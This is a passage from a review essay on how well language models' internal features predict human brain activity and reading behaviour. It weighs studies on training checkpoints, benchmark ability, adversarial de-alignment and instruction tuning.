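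The number of features can't explain that gap, because one of the protein models has 1,280 features per layer and XLM-RoBERTa has at most 1,024. Training on language therefore matters, at least for predicting responses to these sentences.

The protein models are an easy control to beat, however. Their vocabularies consist of single letters that stand for amino acids, so they can't represent English words as a text model does. Even an untrained language model has an advantage over them, because it receives a different input for each word. Parra's separate check on dimensionality doesn't settle whether size helps either, because it reduced the brain data to 50 components but left the models with different numbers of features.

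Computer code is a harder control because, like natural language, it has words, nested structure and references to things mentioned much earlier. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares models trained on simple stories or on one of four collections of code with networks that have random weights. It attributes the brain-like organisation to training on natural language. Like the protein test, this comparison is about training data, so it doesn't show whether any benefit from language training changes as models get larger.

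The podcast recordings could help settle that. Hong and colleagues compared a trained model with an untrained one only for the smallest GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), and training helped at every layer. Repeating the comparison for the other three GPT-Neo models, with the best layer chosen on separate data, would show whether the benefit of training shrinks as models get larger when the test segments come from parts of the story the regression has never seen.

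## Which abilities rise together with brain alignment, and which do not?

A model's abilities change greatly during training, while its size and number of features stay the same. Copies saved during training therefore show what a model has to learn before its features predict brain activity well, without the complications of comparing models of different sizes. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their eight Pythia models at 34 points in training, from random weights to about 300 billion tokens. They used the same five sets of recordings and the same 128 features per model as in their comparison of sizes, and tested every regression on topics or stretches of story that were not used to fit it.

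### Grammar early, knowledge later

For roughly the first 128 million tokens of training, the models predicted brain activity no better than they had with random weights. Scores then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, about 6% of the way through training, and either stayed level or fell after that. The pattern was similar at every model size.

The models were still learning during that time. AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked their formal and functional competence with separate groups of benchmarks. For formal competence they used SyntaxGym, a set of 31 grammar tests, and BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in each of 67,000 pairs. For functional competence they averaged scores on six tests of science knowledge, social understanding, everyday physics and common sense. One of these, PIQA, consists of practical questions, such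 as whether to pour boiled butter onto a plate or into a jar.

Grammar scores levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, roughly when the brain scores did. Functional scores started to rise later and were still rising at the end. To compare the two groups, AlKhamissi and colleagues fitted a single-weight regression that predicted the brain score at each checkpoint from the benchmark score, and tested it on held-out checkpoints. Grammar scores predicted brain scores better in all ten rounds. They conclude that the language network mainly handles the rules and structure of language, and that reasoning and world knowledge depend on other parts of the brain.

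They also checked that the rise in brain scores wasn't a side effect of the method. On the passage dataset, they used the same models to predict activity in the primary visual cortex, which responds to what the words look like. The scores for the visual cortex hardly changed during training, while scores for the language network rose.

The link between grammar and brain alignment is less direct than it looks, because anything else a model learned in its first few billion tokens would track the brain scores about as well. Word meaning is the obvious candidate. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, a study of fMRI responses in the language network, found that word meanings contribute more to the match than sentence structure does. Both findings can be true if models learn word meanings at about the same time as grammar. None of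 the benchmarks would show whether they do, because the functional tests mostly measure how well a model draws conclusions, and BLiMP mixes some questions of meaning in with the grammar.

Brain scores also began to rise before grammar scores did. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail tests hide gradual progress. A model that raises the acceptable sentence's share of a pair's combined probability from 5% to 45% has learned a lot, but it still fails the item.

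Between 250 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, the small SmolLM2 model's average brain score stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 and its grammar score between 0.79 and 0.82, while its accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, rose from 0.47 to 0.56. But its brain scores on the passages reached 1.14 times the estimated noise ceiling, so that estimate must be too low.

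This work hasn't yet tested the other half of the claim, that reasoning depends on other brain areas. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect a model's activity to match areas involved in logical reasoning more closely as its functional scores improve. They couldn't test this because the texts in public datasets don't reliably engage those areas. Most experiments that do engage them compare blocks of hard and easy problems, which gives one measurement per block and none for individual sentences.

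### Where prediction and reading times part company

Early in training, a Pythia model's brain score rose as its next-word prediction improved and as its surprisals matched reading times in the Natural Stories corpus more closely. After about 2 billion tokens, both links faded. In the larger models, late checkpoints with higher brain scores tended to match reading times less well.

Oh and Schuler found that Pythia's fit to reading times peaks at about the same point, after two billion tokens of training. The links fade partly because brain scores stop changing, which leaves little variation for any other measure to correlate with. Flat brain scores alone can't explain the reversal, but it involves small differences between late checkpoints. AlKhamissi and colleagues also correlated surprisal with reading time without the usual controls for word length and frequency.

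### A child's amount of text

If brain scores level off early, a model might reach that level with only about as much language as a person hears while growing up. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) trained four copies of a GPT-2 model on text from books and Wikipedia, one each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The 100-million-word set approximates the amount of language a child hears in their first ten years.

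The team compared the copies with a fully trained GPT-2 on the passage dataset. The copies trained on 1 million and 10 million words predicted brain activity significantly less well, but the one trained on 100 million words did about equally well. Brain scores rose as next-word prediction improved, then leveled off. The team used a shuffled split, so leakage may have inflated every score.

The comparison with children has another weakness. The copy trained on 100 million words processed 1.87 billion tokens, so it must have gone through its text more than a dozen times. The team's second experiment, which followed a GPT-2 model through a collection of 9 billion tokens, suggests that this repetition may matter. After a single pass through about 105 million tokens, the model still scored significantly below the fully trained model, and it caught up only after about a billion. The Pythia models,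 which AlKhamissi and colleagues tested on held-out topics, had barely begun to improve at 128 million tokens. A child's amount of text may be enough for a model that trains on it many times, but the evidence doesn't show that one pass is enough.

### Benchmark scores and brain scores rising together

*Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain* (Mischler, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared finished models and found a strong link between brain scores and the kinds of benchmark that AlKhamissi and colleagues classed as functional. To remove the effect of size, the researchers chose twelve open models that all have about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They reduced each layer to 500 components, so every model also had the same number of features.

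The brain data came from eight surgical patients who listened to 20 to 30 minutes of stories and conversations. Mischler and colleagues analysed 707 electrodes that responded to speech and predicted each electrode's activity in the tenth of a second around the middle of each word. They measured each model's ability by its average score on six tests of reading comprehension and common sense, three of which AlKhamissi and colleagues also used. Galactica scored lowest, at 0.511, and Mistral highest, at 0.686.

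Models with better benchmark results also predicted brain activity better (r = 0.92), and their best-matching layers came earlier in the network (r = −0.81). The order of their layers also followed the order of the brain's processing more closely (r = 0.79). Early layers best matched electrodes near the primary auditory cortex, where speech first reaches the cortex, and later layers matched electrodes farther away. This last correlation was significant only when the models could use at least 50 tokens of context.

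Twelve models is a small sample, and models of the same size can still differ in their training data. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows how much training data can affect alignment. It compared LLaMA 2, trained on about 90% English text, with Baichuan2, trained on about 55% Chinese text. Both models have 7 billion parameters and the same design. The brain recordings came from people listening to *The Little Prince* in their own language. The table gives each model's alignment score as a share of the noise ceiling.

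| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

The English and Chinese listeners were scanned at different sites, but that can't explain why the two models rank in opposite orders for the two groups. If the mix of languages in the training text can change a brain score this much, the text's quality and subject matter may too. Better text would probably also raise a model's benchmark results. The correlation of 0.92 could therefore arise because good training text improves both scores, without either depending on the other.

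*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar correlation over a much wider range of models. Across 36 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, brain alignment had a correlation of 0.89 with results on a public leaderboard that combines six benchmarks. The separate correlations were 0.84 for a set of hard reasoning problems and 0.76 for both competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. This looks like strong evidence that reasoning ability and brain alignment rise together.

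The brain data, however, came from four people looking at photographs in a scanner, not processing language. The models read captions that other people had written for those photographs. Shen and colleagues then compared how the models arranged the captions with how the brain arranged the pictures, using CKA, the measure that AlKhamissi and colleagues had found unreliable. They report no control test with scrambled or mismatched captions. They averaged only the nine best-matching of 180 brain regions and did not separate a model's ability from its size. The result may be informative about how models and people represent the content of a scene, but it is weak evidence about reading or listening.

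Shen and colleagues also followed Pythia models through training and got results similar to those of AlKhamissi and colleagues. Brain alignment settled after about 10% of training, when the models had reached only about half of their final scores on PIQA and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like features may be a necessary step toward higher ability. The order of events can't establish that, because an earlier change need not contribute to a later one.

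### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the brain regions they covered, in how they held out test data and in the range of models they compared.

| Study | Models | Brain data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 8 Pythia models during training | Language network, mostly short written texts | Unseen topics or stretches of story | Brain scores level off while functional scores rise |
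| Mischler and colleagues | 12 finished models of about 7 billion parameters | Speech-responsive electrodes, 20 to 30 minutes of speech | Tenths of the recording | Both rise together (r = 0.92) |
| Shen and colleagues | 36 finished models, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Best 9 of 180 regions, photographs | None held out | Both rise together (r = 0.89) |

The studies' choice of brain regions could explain part of the conflict. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier looked beyond the core language areas and also found that brain scores rose with HellaSwag results among their largest models. Shen and colleagues looked at the whole cortex. If reasoning and world knowledge depend on regions outside the language network, studies that include those regions should find a link between these abilities and brain alignment that a study of the language network misses. But this can't explain the result from Mischler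 and colleagues, because their electrodes were concentrated in auditory and speech areas, which are unlikely to support common sense.

Test splits are another possible explanation. Mischler and colleagues divided their words into ten parts but don't say whether each part was a continuous stretch of speech. If not, leakage between training and test data could have favoured models whose features carry more information about the surrounding text, and those may well be the better models.

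The range of models seems the most likely explanation for the two studies' different results. In the ranking by Mischler and colleagues, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model came third from last, with a score of 0.582. That model, fully trained, is the largest one that AlKhamissi and colleagues followed, so their comparison leaves out most of the gap between weak and strong 7-billion-parameter models. Even if a model's brain scores level off as it trains on one fixed collection of text, a model trained on better text could still score higher. SmolLM2's flat scores are some evidence against this, since it was trained on much more text, but it is also a very small model.

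The texts also matter. Two of the five datasets that AlKhamissi and colleagues used consist of single sentences of six or eight words, which are too short to test whether a model can use a long context. Mischler and colleagues found that stronger models build more context into their features, and that the amount of context correlated strongly with a model's brain score (0.84). Testing the twelve models on held-out passages and the Pythia checkpoints on the patients' recordings would be an easy way to investigate the conflict.

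### Features that are useful for everything

The warning about next-word prediction applies to any ability, because an ability's correlation with brain scores doesn't show that the brain uses that ability. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* illustrates this. Antonello and Huth collected 97 sets of features from language software, including word vectors, next-word predictors, programs that label parts of speech and two translation systems. They used each set to predict the brain activity of five people who listened to about five hours of podcasts, then looked for properties shared by the sets that predicted best.

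Sets of features that were better for predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.78 for how well a set could reproduce the features of a system that translates English into German, though none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. Schrimpf and colleagues took results like the first as evidence that the brain is built to predict words. The researchers who reported these correlations note that, by the same reasoning, the second would imply that the brain understands English by translating it.

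Antonello and Huth's explanation is that the features that best match brain activity are the most general ones. To measure generality, they compressed ordinary word vectors into the 20 numbers most useful for rebuilding each of the 97 feature sets, then checked how well those 20 numbers could rebuild all the other sets. The limit of 20 kept large sets from scoring higher just because of their size. Generality correlated with brain scores at 0.86, slightly but not significantly higher than next-word prediction did. The three correlations can't show which property, if any, causes the match.

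Comparing layers of the same model provides a sharper test. In GPT-2 small, the last of the 12 layers is best at predicting the next word, but the ninth is best at predicting brain activity. When Antonello and Huth put the two layers into one regression, the last layer explained nothing beyond what the ninth did, anywhere in the cortex. If some brain area represented predictions of the next word, the last layer should have explained something extra there. They accept that fMRI may be too slow and coarse to detect such an area, and they don't take their results as evidence that the brain makes no predictions.

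Other evidence for prediction in the brain comes from recordings that seem to contain information about a word before the listener hears it. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses a study by Schönmann and colleagues, which found that the statistics of language can explain this. Neighbouring words are related, so brain activity that reflects the words already heard also carries some information about the next one.

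The feature-discovery account can explain both sets of findings about abilities. On this account, as a model acquires general features, it gets better at grammar tests, most other benchmarks and predicting brain activity. Later gains from knowing more facts or solving harder problems may not change those features much, so they may not raise its brain scores. A new model trained on better text could improve in both ways at once. However, the account doesn't include a way to tell in advance which features count as general, so it is easier to fit to existing results than to use for predicting new ones.

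### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Correlations do not show whether a model would lose anything if its features stopped matching the brain. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this by directly disrupting the match. They used BERT, GPT-2 small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and six people reading stories from a radio show.

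Merlin and Toneva trained each model on two tasks at once. The model continued to predict words in the story, while a small added component learned to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's features. Normally, training adjusts a whole network to reduce its errors. They reversed the adjustment where it passed from the added component into the language model, so training adjusted the component to predict brain activity and the model's features to make that prediction harder.

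This kind of training can damage a model for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain. The researchers therefore trained a control model the same way, but with the brain scans in random order so that they no longer matched the text. They compared the two models only where both predicted words about equally well but the model trained on matching scans was significantly worse at predicting brain activity. For BERT and the Harry Potter recordings, this was true for six of the eight readers.

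More than 200 tests then compared the models on syntax, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. In each test, a simple classifier tried to predict the answer from a model's features, and a model won only if its advantage was statistically significant. Overall, the models trained away from the brain won significantly less often than the controls. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance in the Harry Potter recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent in the radio story recordings, where training had weakened the match with the brain less. The controls were ahead in all five areas of language, but none of those differences was significant when averaged over all models and recordings.

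Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity better. These models outperformed the controls in every combination of model and recordings, most clearly on syntax and meaning. They did better than the original models, which had no extra training, in most combinations but worse in some. The comparison with the original models matters more for improving language models with brain data.

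Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Their experiment shows that the features which predict brain activity also matter for language tests, since removing them lowered test scores even though the models still predicted words well. But we would expect the same result if those features were simply general-purpose ones. The control models were trained to be bad at predicting scrambled scans, which contain no information about the text, so only the models trained on real scans had language information to lose. A stronger control would train a model to be bad at predicting something else that depends on the text, such as the features of the English-to-German translation system. If that did equal damage, the harm would come from losing useful language features, whether or not they resemble the brain's.

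### Emotions and physical objects

Another way to find out which abilities matter is to look at the words for which a model's predictions of brain activity fail. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of people reading two Harry Potter chapters and of one person listening to stories. The recordings were made with MEG, which is fast enough to measure the response to each word. The paper used a regression to predict these responses from GPT-2 XL's features, tested it on continuous stretches of text, and calculated the error for every word.

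Zhou and colleagues then took the 100 sentences with the largest prediction errors and the 100 with the smallest, and had GPT-3 suggest how the two groups differed. Another language model checked each suggestion on sentences that GPT-3 hadn't seen. For the Harry Potter text, the badly predicted sentences tended to be emotionally intense, to involve conflict or body language, or to show characters interacting with their surroundings. The researchers grouped these traits under social and emotional intelligence or physical common sense.

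The support for this grouping is modest. The best suggestion had a validity of only 0.25, on a scale where 0 means it doesn't separate the groups. For the spoken stories, only one of the top ten suggestions was statistically significant. Ten volunteers judged pairs of sentences, and the top suggestions fitted the badly predicted ones better than the bottom suggestions did (p = 0.024). The second-best suggestion for the Harry Potter text was that the badly predicted sentences had complex grammar, which belongs to neither of the two groups.

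Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-2 XL further on one of two sets of questions. Social IQa has questions about people's feelings, such as how someone would feel after bursting into tears at work, and PIQA is the test of everyday physics. Both are among the six functional benchmarks in the Pythia study. After this training, the model better predicted activity at most MEG sensors from about 50 to 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. It predicted words in the rest of the book about as well as before, so better word prediction can't explain the gain.

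This seems to contradict the finding that functional ability has little to do with brain scores, but MEG sensors pick up activity from the whole brain, including areas that process emotions and objects, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues considered only the language network. The improvement also started at 50 milliseconds, when the brain is still registering the shape of a word on the screen, so a better grasp of feelings or physics can hardly be the reason. More convincingly, training on social questions reduced the errors more for words with social content than for other words, between 200 and 275 milliseconds. Training on physical questions did the same for physical words, between 150 and 225 milliseconds. By then the brain has begun to process a word's meaning.

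## Does instruction tuning make models more human-like?

Instruction tuning can make a model much more useful without making it any larger. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters matched people's preferences better than the base GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Tuning also takes little data. Meta's LLaMA was trained on over a trillion tokens, and Alpaca was made from it by tuning on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers.

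A base model and its tuned version have the same number of layers and features per layer, so comparing them separates capability from size. The biases that favour large models in brain studies affect both equally. The two also split words into the same tokens. Tuned models are more capable by most benchmarks, but they are usually worse at predicting ordinary text. For example, tuning raises the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on the Dundee newspaper editorials from 76 to 153.

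### Reading times after tuning

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, compared how well 26 models, seven of them tuned, predict reading times in the Dundee and Natural Stories corpora. For the five tuned models that have an exact base version, the table shows how much adding surprisal improves the regression's fit, along with perplexity on Natural Stories.

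| Model | Dundee fit (base → tuned) | Natural Stories fit (base → tuned) | Perplexity (base → tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 | 45 → 64 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 | 42 → 56 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 | 38 → 52 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 | 50 → 63 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 | 41 → 47 |

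Tuning improved the fit to reading times in eight of the ten comparisons, but it also made every model in the table worse at predicting words, as measured by perplexity. Among the base models in this study, worse prediction went with a better fit, and tuning improved the fit less than that trend would predict. Kuribayashi and colleagues also measured how uncertain each model was before it saw the next word. Across all these measures, tuned models fit reading times worse than the base models' trend predicted in 32 of 34 cases.

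The team suggests that the type of tuning may matter. Falcon was tuned on example answers, while LLaMA 2 also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. The two families differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question. Asking tuned models to complete each sentence as simply as possible improved the fit a little, but small base models still did better.

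*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler measure, the plain correlation between surprisal and the reading times of 179 people on Natural Stories. For half of the models tested, tuning made no difference or lowered the correlation. The correlation hardly changed for the three LLaMA models. It changed much more for Google's T5 models, which learned to fill in gaps in a text, and for one of them it fell from 0.33 to 0.15.

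Further training can improve a model's fit to human reading if it has the right target, as the garden-path training by Yoshida and colleagues did. That training made GPT-2 worse at word prediction and grammar, by about as much as an earlier team found after training on ordinary reading times. Instruction tuning worsens word prediction by a similar amount, but it does not reward a model for expecting what readers expect.

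### A gain in brain scores

The same study by Aw and colleagues is the best-known evidence that tuning makes models more brain-like. They compared 8 base models with 17 tuned versions, ranging from 77 million to 33 billion parameters, using fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, listening to stories and reading a Harry Potter chapter. Tuning raised the average brain score by 6.2%.

To find out why, the team tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA twice on the Alpaca examples, once in full and once with the instructions removed. Brain scores rose in both cases, but more with the instructions. Some of the gain therefore came from training on more text.

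The gains also differed widely between model families. In Aw and colleagues' published scores, the T5 models gained about 7.5% on average and the LLaMA models about 2%. Four GPT-2 models all scored slightly lower after tuning, but the team left them out of the main result because they performed close to chance on the benchmarks. The T5 models also started from lower and more erratic scores. T5-large, for instance, scored 0.08 on the stories where the smaller T5-base scored 0.19, so its tuned versions had plenty of room to improve.

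For the passages and the stories, the team used shuffled splits, which can reward a model for features that merely identify neighbouring sentences. The split for the Harry Potter data was much safer because the team held out a whole scanner run at a time and dropped the measurements at its ends. The gain from tuning was smallest on this dataset, at 3.8%, and it vanished for the LLaMA models, whose five tuned versions scored between 4% below and 1% above their base models. The recordings are noisy, with a ceiling of only 0.10, so the team could have missed a small real gain.

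Aw and colleagues also looked for abilities that go with high brain scores. Among the tuned models, brain scores correlated at 0.81 with results on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and at 0.95 with the logarithm of model size. The correlation with results on 23 difficult reasoning tasks was only 0.38, which was not significant. They conclude that world knowledge is a key factor in how well a model matches the brain.

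However, larger models also know more. In the published scores of the 17 tuned models, MMLU results and the logarithm of size correlate at 0.88. Controlling for size lowers the correlation between MMLU and brain score from 0.81 to about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The data therefore give no evidence that knowledge is related to brain score independently of size.

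Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, found larger and more consistent gains with representational similarity analysis. They tested 23 models on recordings of five people from the passage dataset. After tuning, similarity rose from 0.234 to 0.269 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, slightly above the 0.257 of the 70-billion-parameter base model. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, similarity rose from 0.278 to 0.294. Only one tuned model, a version of Mistral, scored below its base model.

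This method fits no regression, so training data can't leak into test data. But slow drift in the scanner's signal can still raise the score, because it makes a person's responses to sentences from the same passage more similar, and a model's representations of those sentences are also similar. A tuned model that separates topics more sharply could therefore score higher without resembling the brain any better. Ren and colleagues also sampled 1,000 voxels at random from each person's whole brain, so many of them probably had little to do with language.

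Similarity analysis doesn't always show a gain from instruction tuning either. In Aw and colleagues' own analysis, two tuned LLaMA 2 models scored slightly lower than their base versions, while two tuned Gemma models scored higher.

### Size against tuning in one experiment

Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes, with and without instruction tuning, against data from the same readers. The readers' brain activity and eye movements were recorded while they read five short science articles, 148 sentences in all, in a scanner. Fifty people had usable brain data and 51 had usable eye data. The models were the four sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, and Alpaca and Vicuna, two tuned versions of the smaller LLaMAs. Vicuna was tuned on 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT.

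Each sentence appeared whole, and people did not read the words in order. One reader looked at the words of *Could humans live on Mars some day* in the order *humans humans Could humans on Mars on some some day*. The usual encoding model needs words in sequence, so the team instead compared how readers look back at earlier words, as they often do, with the weights a Transformer's attention assigns to earlier words.

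The seven-word Mars sentence has 21 pairs of a word and an earlier word. For each pair, the team counted how often a reader's eyes jumped back from the later word to the earlier one and recorded the brain activity at those moments. Each of the model's attention heads, several of which work in parallel in a layer, assigns one weight to the same pair. Across all the sentences there were 7,388 pairs, and a ridge regression predicted the human data from the weights of all the heads in a layer. The table gives the best layer's score as a share of the noise ceiling.

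| Model | Heads per layer | Backward eye movements | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 12 | 0.179 | 0.384 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 25 | 0.176 | 0.452 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 32 | 0.346 | 0.500 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 32 | 0.352 | 0.501 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 32 | 0.344 | 0.492 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 40 | 0.364 | 0.583 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 40 | 0.374 | 0.579 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 40 | 0.361 | 0.576 |
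| LLaMA, 30 billion | 52 | 0.387 | 0.586 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 64 | 0.406 | 0.624 |

Instruction tuning changed the models' match with eye movements and with brain activity by less than 3% each, and none of the differences was significant. Increasing model size from 7 to 65 billion parameters improved the match with eye movements by 17% and with brain activity by 25%. The eye and brain results are not fully independent, because the team used the same backward eye movements to arrange the brain data.

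Tuned models kept their scores even though they had become worse at predicting the words of the articles. Average loss rose from 4.88 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to 5.38 for Alpaca, its instruction-tuned version. A GPT-2 with 774 million parameters had a lower loss than Alpaca (5.27) but matched readers' eye movements only half as well (0.174 against 0.352).

The finding that larger models are more human-like is less secure than the finding that instruction tuning brings no gain, because larger models also have more attention heads, and ridge regression was the only safeguard against that advantage. For the brain data, the team fitted the regression to 133 sentences and tested it on the other 15, so a model could not score better by fitting noise. For the eye data, the methods text describes no held-out test, but the paper's diagram of the analysis shows a split.

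If the eye regressions were scored on their own training data, the extra heads would have raised the score automatically. Thirty-two extra random predictors explain about 0.4% of the variance across 7,388 pairs. The scores are shares of a ceiling, so if that ceiling were 7% of the variance, 0.4% would account for the whole rise from 0.346 to 0.406.

Two comparisons suggest that the number of heads matters less than this. The largest GPT-2 has twice as many heads as the smallest but did not match eye movements any better. Google's Gemma-Instruct, with 7 billion parameters and 16 heads, scored 0.366, above the 32-head LLaMA of the same size. So the number of heads can't explain why the newer models beat GPT-2 so clearly, though it may explain part of the smaller rise within the LLaMA family.

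*Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, Nastase's commentary on the study, argues that larger models still do better when every model has the same number of features. The evidence for this comes from earlier work, such as the podcast study by Hong and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues did not equalise the number of heads.

The size of the gain also depends on a correction. All the models tend to attend to the first word of a sentence, the previous word or the current word, and the team removed these patterns before fitting the regressions. With the correction, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA matched brain activity 62% better than the smallest GPT-2. Without it, the difference was only 10%, based on scores of 0.700 and 0.639 in the supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*. Instruction tuning made no difference with or without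 the correction.

A second dataset, from 26 people who listened to 20 minutes of *The Little Prince* in Chinese, gave similar results. The base version of LLaMA 3 scored 0.158 with 8 billion parameters and 0.199 with 70 billion. Instruction tuning left the smaller model at 0.158 but lowered the larger one to 0.174. The main paper describes this as no difference between base and tuned models, but the supplement reports the larger model's drop as highly significant.

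### What a passive reader doesn't need

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things in different ways.

| Study | Human data | Taken from the model | Test data | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aw and colleagues | Passages, stories, Harry Potter | All features of the best layer | Shuffled, except Harry Potter | +6.2% on average |
| Ren and colleagues | Words and short passages, 5 people | Average features of the last layer | None needed | Gains of about 5 to 15% in most pairs |
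| Gao and colleagues | Science articles, 50 people | Attention weights | Held-out sentences for brain data | None |

Attention weights show which earlier words a model draws on, while features represent what it computes from them. Tuning could change the features a good deal while barely changing the attention weights. Gao and colleagues found that base and tuned models had very similar attention weights, with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as the main exception. So their null result doesn't rule out that tuning made the features more human-like, though the clean part of the evidence from Aw and colleagues gives little reason to expect a large gain.

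The readers' task may matter more. Tuning had taught the models to respond to requests, but these people had no instruction to carry out while they read or listened, and the sentences they read contained no requests. When Gao and colleagues put *Please translate this sentence into German:* before each sentence, the attention weights of the tuned models changed far more than those of the base models. Five random words in the same place had no such effect.

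If so, tuned models should do better when people have a task. Each science article ended with ten comprehension questions, so readers might have begun to read with questions in mind, but the match with tuned models did not improve as the experiment went on. The Chinese listeners also answered comprehension questions in the scanner. The team used the surprisal that a model assigned to the correct answer to predict brain activity when people pressed the button. The base version did better at 8 billion parameters and the tuned version at 70 billion. The paper and its supplement give different scores for this test but agree on the direction, and one reversal between two pairs of models is weak evidence.

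Studies that also give the model a task have found clearer effects. In *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025), instruction-tuned video models received one of 13 instructions about a film. Their features predicted the brain activity of people watching the film about 15% better than the features of untuned video models did. Other differences between the models could account for some of that gap.

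Tuning might also improve the match in some brain areas and weaken it in others, which an average would hide. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six "experts" from each of three base models, specialised in sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social or abstract content. They used either a prompt or extra training that kept general word prediction close to the base model's. From a database of published brain-imaging studies, they identified the areas that usually respond to each kind of content. For each area, they ranked the six experts by how well each predicted that area relative to the rest of the brain.

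In tests using prompted versions of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 and brain recordings of three people listening to stories, a brain area's own expert ranked 1.94 on average, compared with the 3.5 expected if specialisation had no effect. The matching experts beat chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, significantly in 12. Models trained on odd spelling or pirate English, or prompted to be experts in subjects such as typewriter restoration, did not show the same pattern. Average accuracy over the whole brain hardly changed.

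That is good evidence that training for a purpose can change where a model matches the brain without improving the match overall. It doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning does so, since the experts' material was far narrower. But a study that reports only one average, or looks only at the language network, could miss the effect.

### Answering as people do

Instruction tuning aims to change how a model answers, so its effect should be clearest in tasks where people also give answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model gave to what a person did. In one transcript, a person decides whether strings such as *bunkpunk* and *seaplane* are English words, and wrongly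 rejects *seaplane*. A model scores well on that response only if it gives the mistake a high probability.

Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people's responses better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average gap for instruction tuning was 0.11 standard deviations. This is small, but the gap has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Overconfidence can't fully explain the tuned models' lower scores, because their most likely answer also matched people's choices less often.

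Tuning can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model trained on part of this collection, predicted people's responses better than its base model did on experiments outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. As with the garden-path training, the gain came from training on human responses instead of correct ones.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked 77 open models which of two items, such as a lion and a banjo, was more like a third, and used 35,000 answers from each model to map the similarities between 128 concepts. They compared these maps with one based on the judgements of 12,340 people. Instruction-tuned models matched the human map significantly better than base models did, while model size had little influence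 on how well they matched.

Differences in how the models were tested probably explain much of the conflict. Studdiford and colleagues gave each model a single question and told it to reply only with an item's name, which is what instruction tuning teaches. A base model got no example to imitate, only the word *Answer:* at the end, so it may have organized the concepts much as people do and still answered badly. The transcripts that Binz and colleagues used cover a whole session, so a base model could pick up the format, and the person's habits, from earlier answers.

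In the comparison by Binz and colleagues, reasoning models, which get further training that rewards correct answers, differed most from their base versions, by 0.14 standard deviations. Across all kinds of tuning, the gaps were widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. They suggest that base models learn people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

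A reasoning model might still resemble people in which problems are hard for it. The length of its written reasoning is a rough measure of effort, since it can write more tokens for a difficult problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports such a match on problems that require finding the best explanation for some facts. The two results are compatible, because a model can write the longest reasoning for the problems that slow people down and still avoid the wrong answers that people give.

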